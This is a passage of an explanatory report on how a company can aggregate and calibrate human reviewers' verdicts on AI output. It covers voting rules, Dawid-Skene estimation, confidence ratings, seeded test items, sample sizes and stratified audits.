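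Majority voting is optimal for an odd number of equally accurate reviewers when the share of faulty answers is between the reviewers' error rate and one minus that rate. This range doesn't depend on the number of reviewers, because the closest possible result is always a one-vote margin. Many pipelines will fall outside the range, since most of the AI's answers may be correct. Even so, a company might reasonably want a second look at an answer with a 31% chance of being faulty.

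"Optimal" here means the best use of the votes alone, which can't show when one reviewer knows much more than the others about a particular item.

### Weighting by track record

When reviewers differ in accuracy, the company can measure each reviewer's accuracy on seeded items, which have known answers, and weight their answers by the log-odds of that accuracy. *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation* describes a cruder version that drops people who did badly in training and counts the rest equally.

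Estimating the weights takes a fair amount of data. If a reviewer gets 17 of 20 seeded items right, their true accuracy could plausibly be from 64% to 95%. The corresponding weights run from about 0.6 to 2.9, so the estimate is little help in deciding whether this reviewer should outvote two colleagues.

This problem can make individual weights impractical. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models. Each model had diagnosed every case, so the researchers could weight each one separately. Many physicians had diagnosed only one or a few cases, so the physicians all shared one weight. Groups that combined physicians and models still did better than groups of only physicians or only models.

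### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene's method, which Oyama and colleagues extended to use confidence, needs only the reviewers' votes. It starts with initial labels, for instance from majority vote, then alternates between estimating each reviewer's error rates and re-estimating the labels until the estimates stop changing much. Each reviewer has one error rate for faulty answers and another for correct ones.

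After the first guess, the labels become probabilities, using formulas given in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026). To find the chance that an answer is faulty, the method multiplies the estimated share of faulty answers by how often each reviewer gives faulty answers the verdict they gave this one. It does the same for "correct", then scales the two products to add up to one. When the method updates the error rates, an answer with a 70% chance of being faulty counts as 0.7 of a faulty answer and 0.3 of a correct one.

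For example, suppose Reviewers E, F and G review the same 100 answers. All three agree on 47. E is the lone dissenter on 11, F on 21 and G on 21. For simplicity, assume that half of the answers are faulty and that each reviewer errs equally often on faulty and correct answers.

The first guess is the majority verdict, which E shares on 89 answers and F and G on 79 each. If we treat agreement with the majority as accuracy, E has a 36% chance of being right when F and G both disagree with E. The 11 answers on which E stands alone therefore count only partly against E and only partly in favor of F and G, so the next round changes all the estimates.

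| Round | E's estimated accuracy | F's and G's estimated accuracy | Chance that E is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

By the end, the pipeline accepts E's verdict in all 11 cases where E disagrees with the other two. If the final estimates are right, the pipeline's accuracy rises from 89% to 95% without any known answers.

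The evidence for E's accuracy is how often each pair of reviewers agrees. E agrees with F on 68 answers and with G on 68, while F and G agree on only 58. If reviewers make their mistakes independently, two weak reviewers will agree with a strong one more often than with each other.

With only two reviewers, the method can't determine how accurate each one is. If they agree on 68% of answers, it is equally possible that one is right 95% of the time and the other 70%, or that each is right 80% of the time. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) states that the method needs at least three informative reviewers with independent errors, and that even then its repeated steps may not reach the best solution.

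*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which Dawid and Skene's method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority voting, with three, five or seven votes per item. Some of the simulated reviewers were adversarial, and without them the advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points. It rose to 8.7 to 10.8 points when reviewers missed positive cases more often than they raised false alarms. Reviewers of AI work who accept too much make this kind of error, and the method can correct for it because it estimates two error rates per reviewer. However, the simulated reviewers erred independently, as the method assumes.

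### When agreement misleads

If reviewers share errors, the method can favor the less accurate ones. Suppose E is still right 95% of the time, but F and G rely on the same cues and always give the same verdict, which is right 70% of the time. They agree with E on only 68% of answers, so the method estimates that F and G are always right and that E is right 68% of the time. It then assigns their verdict a probability of 100% in every dispute, although E is right in 89% of them.

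Seeded items would reveal F and G's true accuracy, but that might not be enough. Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example with three AI judges in which a calculation uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes that their errors are independent, and it chooses the wrong label with near certainty.

Error rates are also harder to estimate when reviewers specialize. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) contrasts two imaginary crowds. In one, a few experts work among many people who answer at random, and Dawid and Skene's method can identify the experts, whom the others would outvote under majority voting. In the other, some workers are expert in only one type of item. The method gives these workers most of the weight on every item and mislabels the other type, while majority voting still works well. A company whose reviewers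 specialize should therefore estimate their error rates separately by subject, which leaves even fewer items for each estimate.

### Probabilities from votes

Even when reviewers don't state their confidence, a pipeline can also estimate it from their votes, for example by using the share who chose the winning verdict. It could then use this estimate to decide which group verdicts to recheck. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* tested measures like this on 39 sets of human labels and found them poorly calibrated, some too high and others too low.

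The share of reviewers who back a verdict usually understates the chance that it is right. If half of the answers under review are faulty, and three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a two-to-one verdict is right 80% of the time, but its vote share is only 67%. Dawid and Skene's method usually overstates that chance, likely in part because reviewers make some of the same errors.

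The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every probability by the same number. Dividing by two, for example, turns odds of 36 to 1 into 6 to 1, or 97% into 86%. The researchers chose the number using items with known answers. They also tried averaging the probabilities from majority voting with those from Dawid and Skene's method before scaling, so that the two methods' opposite errors would partly cancel.

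| Expected calibration error, 39 human datasets | Majority vote | Dawid and Skene |
|---|---|---|
| As produced | 12.0 points | 13.6 points |
| After temperature scaling | 10.6 points | 5.9 points |
| After averaging, then temperature scaling | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |

A company that doesn't use stated confidence still has to recalibrate if it wants to act on probabilities, and for that it needs some cases with known answers. But it can recalibrate the group's output once instead of correcting each reviewer separately.

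### Asking what other reviewers will say

Counting votes fails when most people make the same mistake, and Koriat's experiments showed that relying on confidence often fails then too. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes also asking people to predict how others will vote. Its "surprisingly popular" rule chooses the verdict that gets more votes than people predicted. If 70% of reviewers vote "fine" and 30% vote "faulty", but their average predictions were 85% and 15%, the rule chooses "faulty".

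The rule assumes that people who know an uncommon fact also know it is uncommon. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. The average predicted share of "yes" votes is therefore higher than the actual share. A reviewer who spots a subtle bug might similarly expect colleagues to miss it.

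Prelec and colleagues also prove that votes and confidence alone can't always identify the right answer, even when everyone is honest and reasons perfectly. They construct two questions that get the same replies. Two thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence, and one third say no with 83% confidence, but the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second. The questions differ in the vote people would expect if the other answer were right. On the first question, 95% would have said yes if yes were right, so 67% is surprisingly low. On the second, only 17% would have said yes if no were right, so 67% is surprisingly high.

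In experiments with 490 items on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 items for which the researchers also tested methods that use confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference could be due to chance.

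The choice of questions favored the rule. Every question about capitals named the state's most populous city, which is often not the capital. The researchers also chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. The skin lesion study, in which dermatologists judged whether lesions were malignant, is closer to ordinary review. The rule did best there too, but only 12 or 13 of the 25 dermatologists judged each image set.

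Later results were less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues tested the rule on predictions of sports results and American elections in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020).

| Share of outcomes predicted correctly | Equal votes | Confidence-weighted votes | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all participants | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
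| Football, top scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| Elections, all participants | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| Elections, top scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

The rule came first in four of the five comparisons, but among the football experts it beat confidence weighting by one game out of 216. The rule seems to need people who know the subject, and their saying that they know it isn't enough. Among participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the rule got only 71.8% of the elections right, compared with 77.3% for equal votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the rule did no better than majority voting among AI agents, possibly because the agents have fewer of the shared biases that the rule corrects.

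Small panels are a serious obstacle for an oversight pipeline. In simulations with ideal respondents, the rule still did fairly well in small groups. But if three reviewers routinely expect 75% of their colleagues to say "fine", the rule would overturn every two-to-one vote for "fine", because 67% is less than 75%. A reviewer who wants "faulty" to win can also game the rule by predicting very few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this with a scoring system that rewards honest answers and accurate predictions.

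### Watching how reviewers work

Review software usually records how long reviewers take and whether they change their minds, so a company might infer their reliability without asking them anything. Sinha and Pandey tested this on 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers, who confirmed or corrected an AI's categories for financial transactions. They scored each bookkeeper's work for each client, giving high scores for a moderate pace, few changes to earlier decisions, and long runs of the same decision. They then checked how often other reviewers later overturned the bookkeeper's corrections.

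Corrections by bookkeepers with high behavior scores survived 68.8% of the time, while those by low scorers survived 98.7% of the time, the opposite of what the score should predict. Sinha and Pandey then compared two groups of bookkeepers who rarely revised their own decisions. In one group, 99.2% of corrections survived, and the average score was 70.1. In the other, only 5.2% survived, but the average score was higher, at 76.2.

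The gap between 99.2% and 5.2% is partly a product of the analysis, because the researchers sorted people into the groups by survival, with a cutoff of 85%. Since about 98.4% of all corrections survived, the second group also can't have made many, averaging fewer than five per bookkeeper and client. Some of that group's survival rates may therefore rest on two or three decisions.

Survival is also only a proxy for being right. A wrong correction survives if nobody checks it, and a mistaken colleague can overturn a right one. The paper calls the second group overconfident, but nobody asked them how confident they were. Both researchers work for Docyt, which makes the accounting software. Despite these weaknesses, the study gives good reason to check the results before treating quick, decisive work as a sign of expertise.

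The logs were more useful for predicting which of the AI's categories needed correction. Sinha and Pandey trained a model on the AI's confidence, the size of the transaction, and how often reviewers had confirmed earlier categories for the same vendor, category or client. Its AUROC for predicting whether a reviewer would confirm the AI's category was 0.845, compared with 0.662 for the AI's confidence alone. Reviewers had corrected 92.5% of the 20% of transactions that the model rated least likely to be confirmed. The remaining 80% contained 29.1% of all corrections, compared with 36.3% when transactions were selected by the AI's confidence instead.

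Answer time can give some information about individual verdicts. In *Analysis of Collective Human Intelligence for Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions*, Rinner, Kittler and colleagues (2020) used it as a stand-in for confidence. Their 1,245 participants had up to 25 seconds to assign each image of a skin lesion to one of seven categories. The researchers called an answer confident if it took no longer than that person's average.

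| | Fast answers | Slow answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 74.1% | 55.6% | 68.4% |
| One non-expert | 61.4% | 51.9% | 58.6% |
| Eight non-experts, most common answer | 68.4% | 59.3% | 68.5% |

Fast answers were right more often, especially among experts. Splitting answers by speed gives an AUROC of roughly 0.6 for experts and 0.55 for non-experts, similar to some of the stated confidence ratings in the debate experiments. But with eight non-experts, using only the fast answers was no better than using every answer. Like confidence weighting, answer speed helped less once several people had voted.

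Slower work may be a good sign in other kinds of review. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with AI-written code, participants spent longer on the tasks where they recognized the hidden defect. Slowness suggests hesitation when a reviewer is judging an image, but it may reflect thoroughness when the reviewer is checking code. To learn which applies, a company would need cases from its own queue with known answers. Reviewers who found out that the company was timing them could also change their pace.

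### One reviewer, one item

All the voting methods need several people to review the same answer, and many companies can afford only one. A track record works for a single reviewer but assigns the same figure to all their verdicts, so it can't show which ones to recheck. Splitting the record by subject or length helps only as much as those categories differ in difficulty.

Answer times in the logs add a little information because they vary from item to item, but they are a weak signal whose meaning depends on the task. A model like Sinha and Pandey's can flag AI output that looks doubtful, but it does so before the reviewer has seen the item. If the reviewer then accepts a long proof without having followed the fourth step, neither the prediction nor the reviewer's record will change. To find out, the company would have to ask the reviewer, and the answer would help only if the reviewer had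 noticed the missed step.

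## How can a pipeline test whether its reviewers' confidence helps?

A company can collect confidence ratings for a trial period without acting on them, then work out what each rule for using them would have decided. It needs items with known answers, and many of them if the expected gain is small.

### Collecting the ratings

Reviewers should give their verdict and confidence together, before they see an AI judge's opinion or discuss the item. Discussion can raise confidence without improving accuracy, as it did for Koriat's students, so a rating collected afterward would partly reflect how persuasive the reviewer's colleagues were.

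The wording of the confidence question also matters. If a reviewer has just rejected an answer, "How confident are you in this answer?" could refer to the answer or to the reviewer's verdict. "How likely is it that your verdict is right?" avoids this ambiguity.

### Seeded items that resemble real faults

The best source of seeded items is the company's own history, especially answers that reviewers accepted and someone later found to be wrong. Some of these contain plausible errors, which are hard to invent.

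If the company has to plant faults, it should plant different kinds. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A test with only inserted mistakes would not have revealed this weakness.

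The result also depends on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts to check an AI's 1-to-5 scores for teaching videos, after replacing some scores with wrong ones that looked like the rest. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that some errors were deliberate. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted scores and 10% of the AI's correct ones. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so a company could make its reviewers look good or bad by choosing the size of the errors.

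Dong and colleagues also discarded eight of their 34 planted scores, because the experts had no clear consensus or because checking the score required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test fairer but removes some of the hardest faults. Such screening can exclude faults like one in a biology video, which was not planted. The video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation, while the AI flagged it. A company should keep items like this if it can establish the truth without relying on its reviewers' opinions.

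Seeded items can also change how people review the next item. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the result is a good reason to place seeded items at random.

Finally, the share of faulty items among the seeds will probably be higher than in the real queue, because the company needs enough faults to study. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of faulty answers and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones:

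| Verdict | How often it is right if half the items are faulty | How often it is right if 10% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 70% | 96% |
| "Faulty" | 92% | 57% |

Recalibrating on the seeded items without adjusting for this would make the reviewer's acceptances look much less reliable, and the rejections much more reliable, than they are. The company should measure how often each combination of verdict and confidence occurs on faulty items and, separately, on correct ones, then weight the two rates by the shares of faulty and correct items in the real queue.

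Missed faults and false alarms can also be measured on different data. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured an AI checker's misses with 90 mistakes researchers had inserted into papers, and its false alarms by having people examine 316 problems it had flagged in published papers. A company can test its reviewers the same way. Their real rejections are easy to find and recheck for false alarms, but the faults they missed are hidden among the acceptances, so the company can insert known faults to measure misses.

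### Comparing the rules

The company should divide the items at random into two parts, keeping all the verdicts on an item together. It uses the first part to recalibrate confidence and set any thresholds, and the second to compare the rules. If several people review each item, four rules are worth comparing:

| Rule | Weight of each vote |
|---|---|
| Equal votes | The same for everyone |
| Accuracy weights | Log-odds of the reviewer's overall accuracy |
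| Confidence weights | Log-odds of how often all reviewers are right at that confidence level |
| Both together | Log-odds of how often this reviewer is right at that confidence level |

The comparison between the last rule and accuracy weights is the most informative, because it shows what confidence adds to a track record.

When each item has only one reviewer, the company can compare which errors a fixed number of rechecks would find if it rechecked the least confident verdicts, random verdicts, or verdicts on the task types with the most errors. All three rules should have the same budget, so if the confidence question and the extra seeded items take 5% of reviewers' time, the rules that ignore confidence should get 5% more reviews or rechecks.

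Whoever runs the test should report missed faults and false alarms separately for each type of task. A rule that prevents ten false alarms and lets through five more faults raises overall accuracy, but a company that checks medical software would probably not want it.

### How many items the test needs

Suppose a company has 200 verdicts on seeded items, of which 180 were right and 20 wrong, and confidence separates the two with an AUROC of 0.65. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in such an estimate. With *A* for the AUROC, *r* for the number of right verdicts and *w* for the number of wrong ones, it is

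SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*r* − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*w* − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*r* × *w*).

*Q*₁ is the chance that two random right verdicts both have higher confidence than a random wrong one, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one random right verdict has higher confidence than two random wrong ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as *A*/(2 − *A*) and 2*A*²/(1 + *A*), which gives 0.481 and 0.512 here. Then

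SE² = [0.2275 + 179 × 0.0590 + 19 × 0.0896] / 3,600 = 0.0035,

so the standard error is about 0.06. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 0.53 to 0.77. Confidence could be almost useless or about as good as that of the imaginary Reviewer B, whose AUROC was 0.74. The approximations assume a particular shape for the distribution of ratings, and with the opposite shape the standard error would be 0.07.

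The estimate is imprecise mainly because there are only 20 wrong verdicts. Adding 820 right verdicts and no wrong ones would only reduce the standard error from 0.059 to 0.055. With 100 right and 100 wrong verdicts, it would be 0.039. Difficult seeded items are therefore more useful than easy ones, as long as they resemble real work.

A weaker link between confidence and accuracy is much harder to detect. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the sure and unsure judgments had an AUROC of about 0.58. A company whose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time would need about 1,100 verdicts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from 0.5.

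Comparing two AUROCs takes even more data. According to Hanley and McNeil, detecting a difference between 0.825 and 0.90 with 80% probability takes 176 cases of each kind in each of two separate samples. A company comparing two review interfaces would therefore need 176 wrong verdicts and 176 correct ones from each interface. Fewer are enough if both ratings come from the same verdicts, for instance when reviewers rate both their confidence and how thoroughly they checked, because the two AUROCs then share much of their chance error, which cancels out in the comparison. To account for this, *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* subtracts twice the covariance of the two estimates from the sum of their variances.

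A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that a voting rule will improve, so the company also has to compare the rules' decisions. Suppose two rules disagree on 10% of items, and the better one is right on 60% of those. It is then 2 percentage points more accurate overall, which is about what log-odds weights added for seven people in Hasan and Trueblood's cell image study. The company would need nearly 2,000 items to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

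The company can compare the two rules without knowing the truth about all 2,000 items. When the rules give the same verdict, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 200 or so disagreements affect the comparison. Once it has set the weights, the company can run both rules on its real queue and have an expert settle only the items on which they disagree.

### Pooling reviewers

Few companies can collect 1,000 seeded verdicts from each reviewer, and individual scores can be unstable. Rahnev altered 2% of people's confidence ratings to make them less informative. The 17 measures of resolution he tested fell by an average of 0.35 standard deviations of their normal random variation with 50 ratings per score, and by 1.04 with 400. On most of the measures, people's scores also agreed poorly with their earlier ones when they returned for another test. A company shouldn't rank its reviewers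 by AUROCs based on a few dozen items each.

Pooling verdicts from several reviewers helps, but it can mix up their rating habits with how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. *Measuring metacognitive performance* points out that a person's general preference for high or low ratings doesn't affect AUROC. This is only true within one person's ratings. If the pool combines a cautious expert and a boastful novice, their different habits can hide the fact that each is less confident when wrong. The company should calculate an AUROC for each reviewer and then average them, giving more weight to reviewers with more data.

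In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they spent longer than they usually did. But people who generally gave high ratings didn't spend significantly longer than people who generally gave low ones.

Pooling also makes the standard error formula understate the uncertainty. Ten reviewers who judge the same 20 items produce 200 verdicts, but one misleading item can cause ten errors. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns similarly about studies that count several lesions from one patient as independent cases. The company can fix this simply by drawing whole items at random, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, and then recalculating the result. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Dong and colleagues resampled whole videos this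 way. If the company wants the result to apply to future reviewers, it should also resample reviewers.

*Partial pooling* is a compromise between one recalibration for everyone and a separate one for each person. It treats the group's record as a set of earlier verdicts by the reviewer, as in the example of the newly hired expert, but separately for each confidence level. Suppose Reviewer H was right on five of ten seeded items marked "90%", while the group was right on 80% of such items. If the group's record counts as 20 verdicts, H's "90%" becomes 70% (21 right out of 30). A statistical model can choose from the data how many verdicts the group's record should count as.

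*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* applies partial pooling to a curve, so that ratings at every level help to estimate the correction at each one:

log-odds of being right = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β.

With α = 0.5 and β = 0, a stated confidence of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 75% (odds of 3 to 1). If a reviewer's α is near zero, their stated confidence is uninformative. The model estimates α and β for each reviewer but pulls them toward the group's averages, which matters most for reviewers with little data.

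### Which scale to use

People use far fewer than the 101 levels on a percentage scale. The participants in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* often rounded to multiples of 5 or 10, and almost half of their initial estimates were at most 10% or at least 90%. Some used the whole scale fairly evenly, while others repeatedly chose a few values that expressed high certainty.

Shorter scales lose little information. In data from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-level scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". The reader's AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same data. Merging the three middle levels, leaving three in total, lowers the reader's AUROC to 0.878. Merging the ratings into just "normal" and "abnormal" lowers it to 0.819. These figures measure how well the reader separated abnormal scans from normal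 ones, not right verdicts from wrong ones, but merging levels should have a similar effect on both.

Three to five confidence levels are a sensible choice for a company with little data, since 200 seeded items spread over four levels give about 50 per level. Percentages are better if the company plans to fit a curve, and it can group them later. The studies of people reviewing AI work used different scales on different tasks, so they can't show which scale works best.

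Hasan and Trueblood found that hesitant answers still contain some information, so an "unsure" option is useful as long as reviewers also have to give a verdict. If "unsure" replaces the verdict, the company can't learn whether those reviewers would have been right, and their measured accuracy will rise simply because they skip the hard items.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score, gives reviewers their best expected score when they state what they believe. If a reviewer believes a verdict has a 70% chance of being right and says so, the expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 100% instead raises it to 0.30. In general, the expected penalty increases by the square of the gap between the stated and believed probabilities.

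A rule that seems equally fair can reward exaggeration. If the penalty were the plain distance between the stated probability and the outcome, a reviewer who is 70% sure would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, participants' chance of winning a $4 bonus was one minus their Brier score in the final test. This scoring rule is proper, but the incentive is weak. Someone who said 90% on every item where they believed 70% would reduce their chance of the bonus by 4 percentage points, which is worth 16 cents. Scoring rules also can't give people knowledge they lack, which may be why earlier studies found that the rules didn't improve calibration.

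Reviewers have a reason to exaggerate their confidence once they know that it gives their votes more weight. Recalibration removes the benefit of constant exaggeration, but it works less well against someone who exaggerates only when they care about the result. Suppose a reviewer states 95% confidence on 100 items. The figure is honest for 95 of them, but on the other five the reviewer's judgments are no better than coin flips. The reviewer will be right on about 93% of the 100 items, so recalibration will still give the five dishonest votes nearly full weight.

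A small bonus won't prevent this. With the $4 rule, saying 95% instead of 70% on one item in 100 reduces the expected bonus by a quarter of a cent. Seeded items can help if reviewers can't recognize them, and the company can also audit the votes that decided a close result.

Reviewers will tend to overstate their confidence if low confidence leads to a second review that might embarrass them, and to understate it if low confidence lets them hand over tedious items. A trial in which confidence has no consequences can't detect these reactions, so the company should test again after the new rule takes effect.

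### Audits that don't rely on confidence being accurate

Stated confidence can also make an audit more efficient, and for this purpose it doesn't matter if reviewers are miscalibrated or even dishonest. The company groups the verdicts by stated confidence, checks a random sample from each group, and weights each group's error rate by the group's size.

Suppose reviewers gave 1,000 verdicts last month, and the company can afford to check 200:

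| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Checked | Found wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Medium | 200 | 60 | 9 | 15% |
| Low | 100 | 40 | 14 | 35% |

The auditors found errors in 28 of the 200 verdicts, or 14%, but that figure is too high because they checked a larger share of the doubtful verdicts. The correct estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.1 × 35% = 10%. Its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a simple random sample of 200. A simple random sample would need about 235 checks to be equally precise.

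The estimate is unbiased whether or not confidence predicts errors, because each sample is random within its group. If every group had the same 10% error rate, this audit would have a standard error of 2.1 points, slightly worse than a simple random sample. Checking the same share of every group avoids that risk, because it is at worst about as precise as simple random sampling.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, tested this method on AI models' confidence in their own answers. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, was right on 80.54% of 8,000 multiple-choice questions. In 5,000 simulated audits of 200 answers each, the typical error was 2.46 points when each group was checked in proportion to its size. The error was 4.56 points when every group got the same number of checks, because most answers were in one large group that got too few. Simple random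 sampling would give an error of about 2.8 points by the standard formula, so even informative confidence reduced the error only modestly.

The estimate is most precise when the company checks more items in groups that are large or have error rates near 50%. The company doesn't know those rates in advance, so Choi and colleagues suggest checking about ten items in each group first and using the results to allocate the remaining checks. A simple average of both rounds could be biased, because the early results influenced the later sample sizes. They therefore treat the first-round items as known and use the second round only to estimate the error rate among the remaining items.

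Auditors make mistakes too. Suppose they approve 95% of right verdicts and 20% of wrong ones. If 90% of verdicts are right, the auditors will approve 0.95 × 90% + 0.20 × 10% = 87.5%. Choi and colleagues reverse this calculation to recover the true figure: (87.5% − 20%) / (95% − 20%) = 90%. The company first has to measure the auditors' error rates on cases whose answers are thoroughly established.

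Using an AI judge as the auditor doesn't necessarily save human work, because people also have to measure the judge's errors. Choi and colleagues compared 56 pairings of an AI judge with the model it checked. On text questions, only six pairings could in theory need fewer human labels than a direct random audit, and on questions with images, none could.

The audit also tests confidence on real work, using faults that the AI produced and the reviewers missed rather than seeded ones. In the example, error rates rise from 5% to 35% as confidence falls, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72.

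### When to repeat the test

A new AI model may make different mistakes even if its overall accuracy stays the same. Dong and colleagues ran their AI scoring system with a Gemini model and then with a GPT model, and both versions' scores were about equally far from the experts' consensus. But the Gemini version scored visual qualities too high by 0.67 points on average, while the GPT version was off by only 0.06. Reviewers who had learned to distrust the Gemini version's visual scores would look for the wrong fault in the GPT version.

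A pipeline should also repeat the test when it gets new reviewers. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, so a recalibration based on one of these groups could be badly wrong for another. A new type of task or a redesigned review interface is also a reason to repeat the test.

Between full tests, a few seeded items can reveal a large drop in accuracy. Suppose a reviewer's very confident verdicts have been right 90% of the time, and the company raises an alarm if at least six of the next 20 are wrong. If accuracy hasn't changed, the chance of a false alarm is about 1%. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, as in the example of the security engineer who moved to medical software, the alarm will go off about 87% of the time. But if accuracy has fallen only to 85%, the alarm will go off about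 7% of the time, so the company will need regular audits to notice a slow decline.
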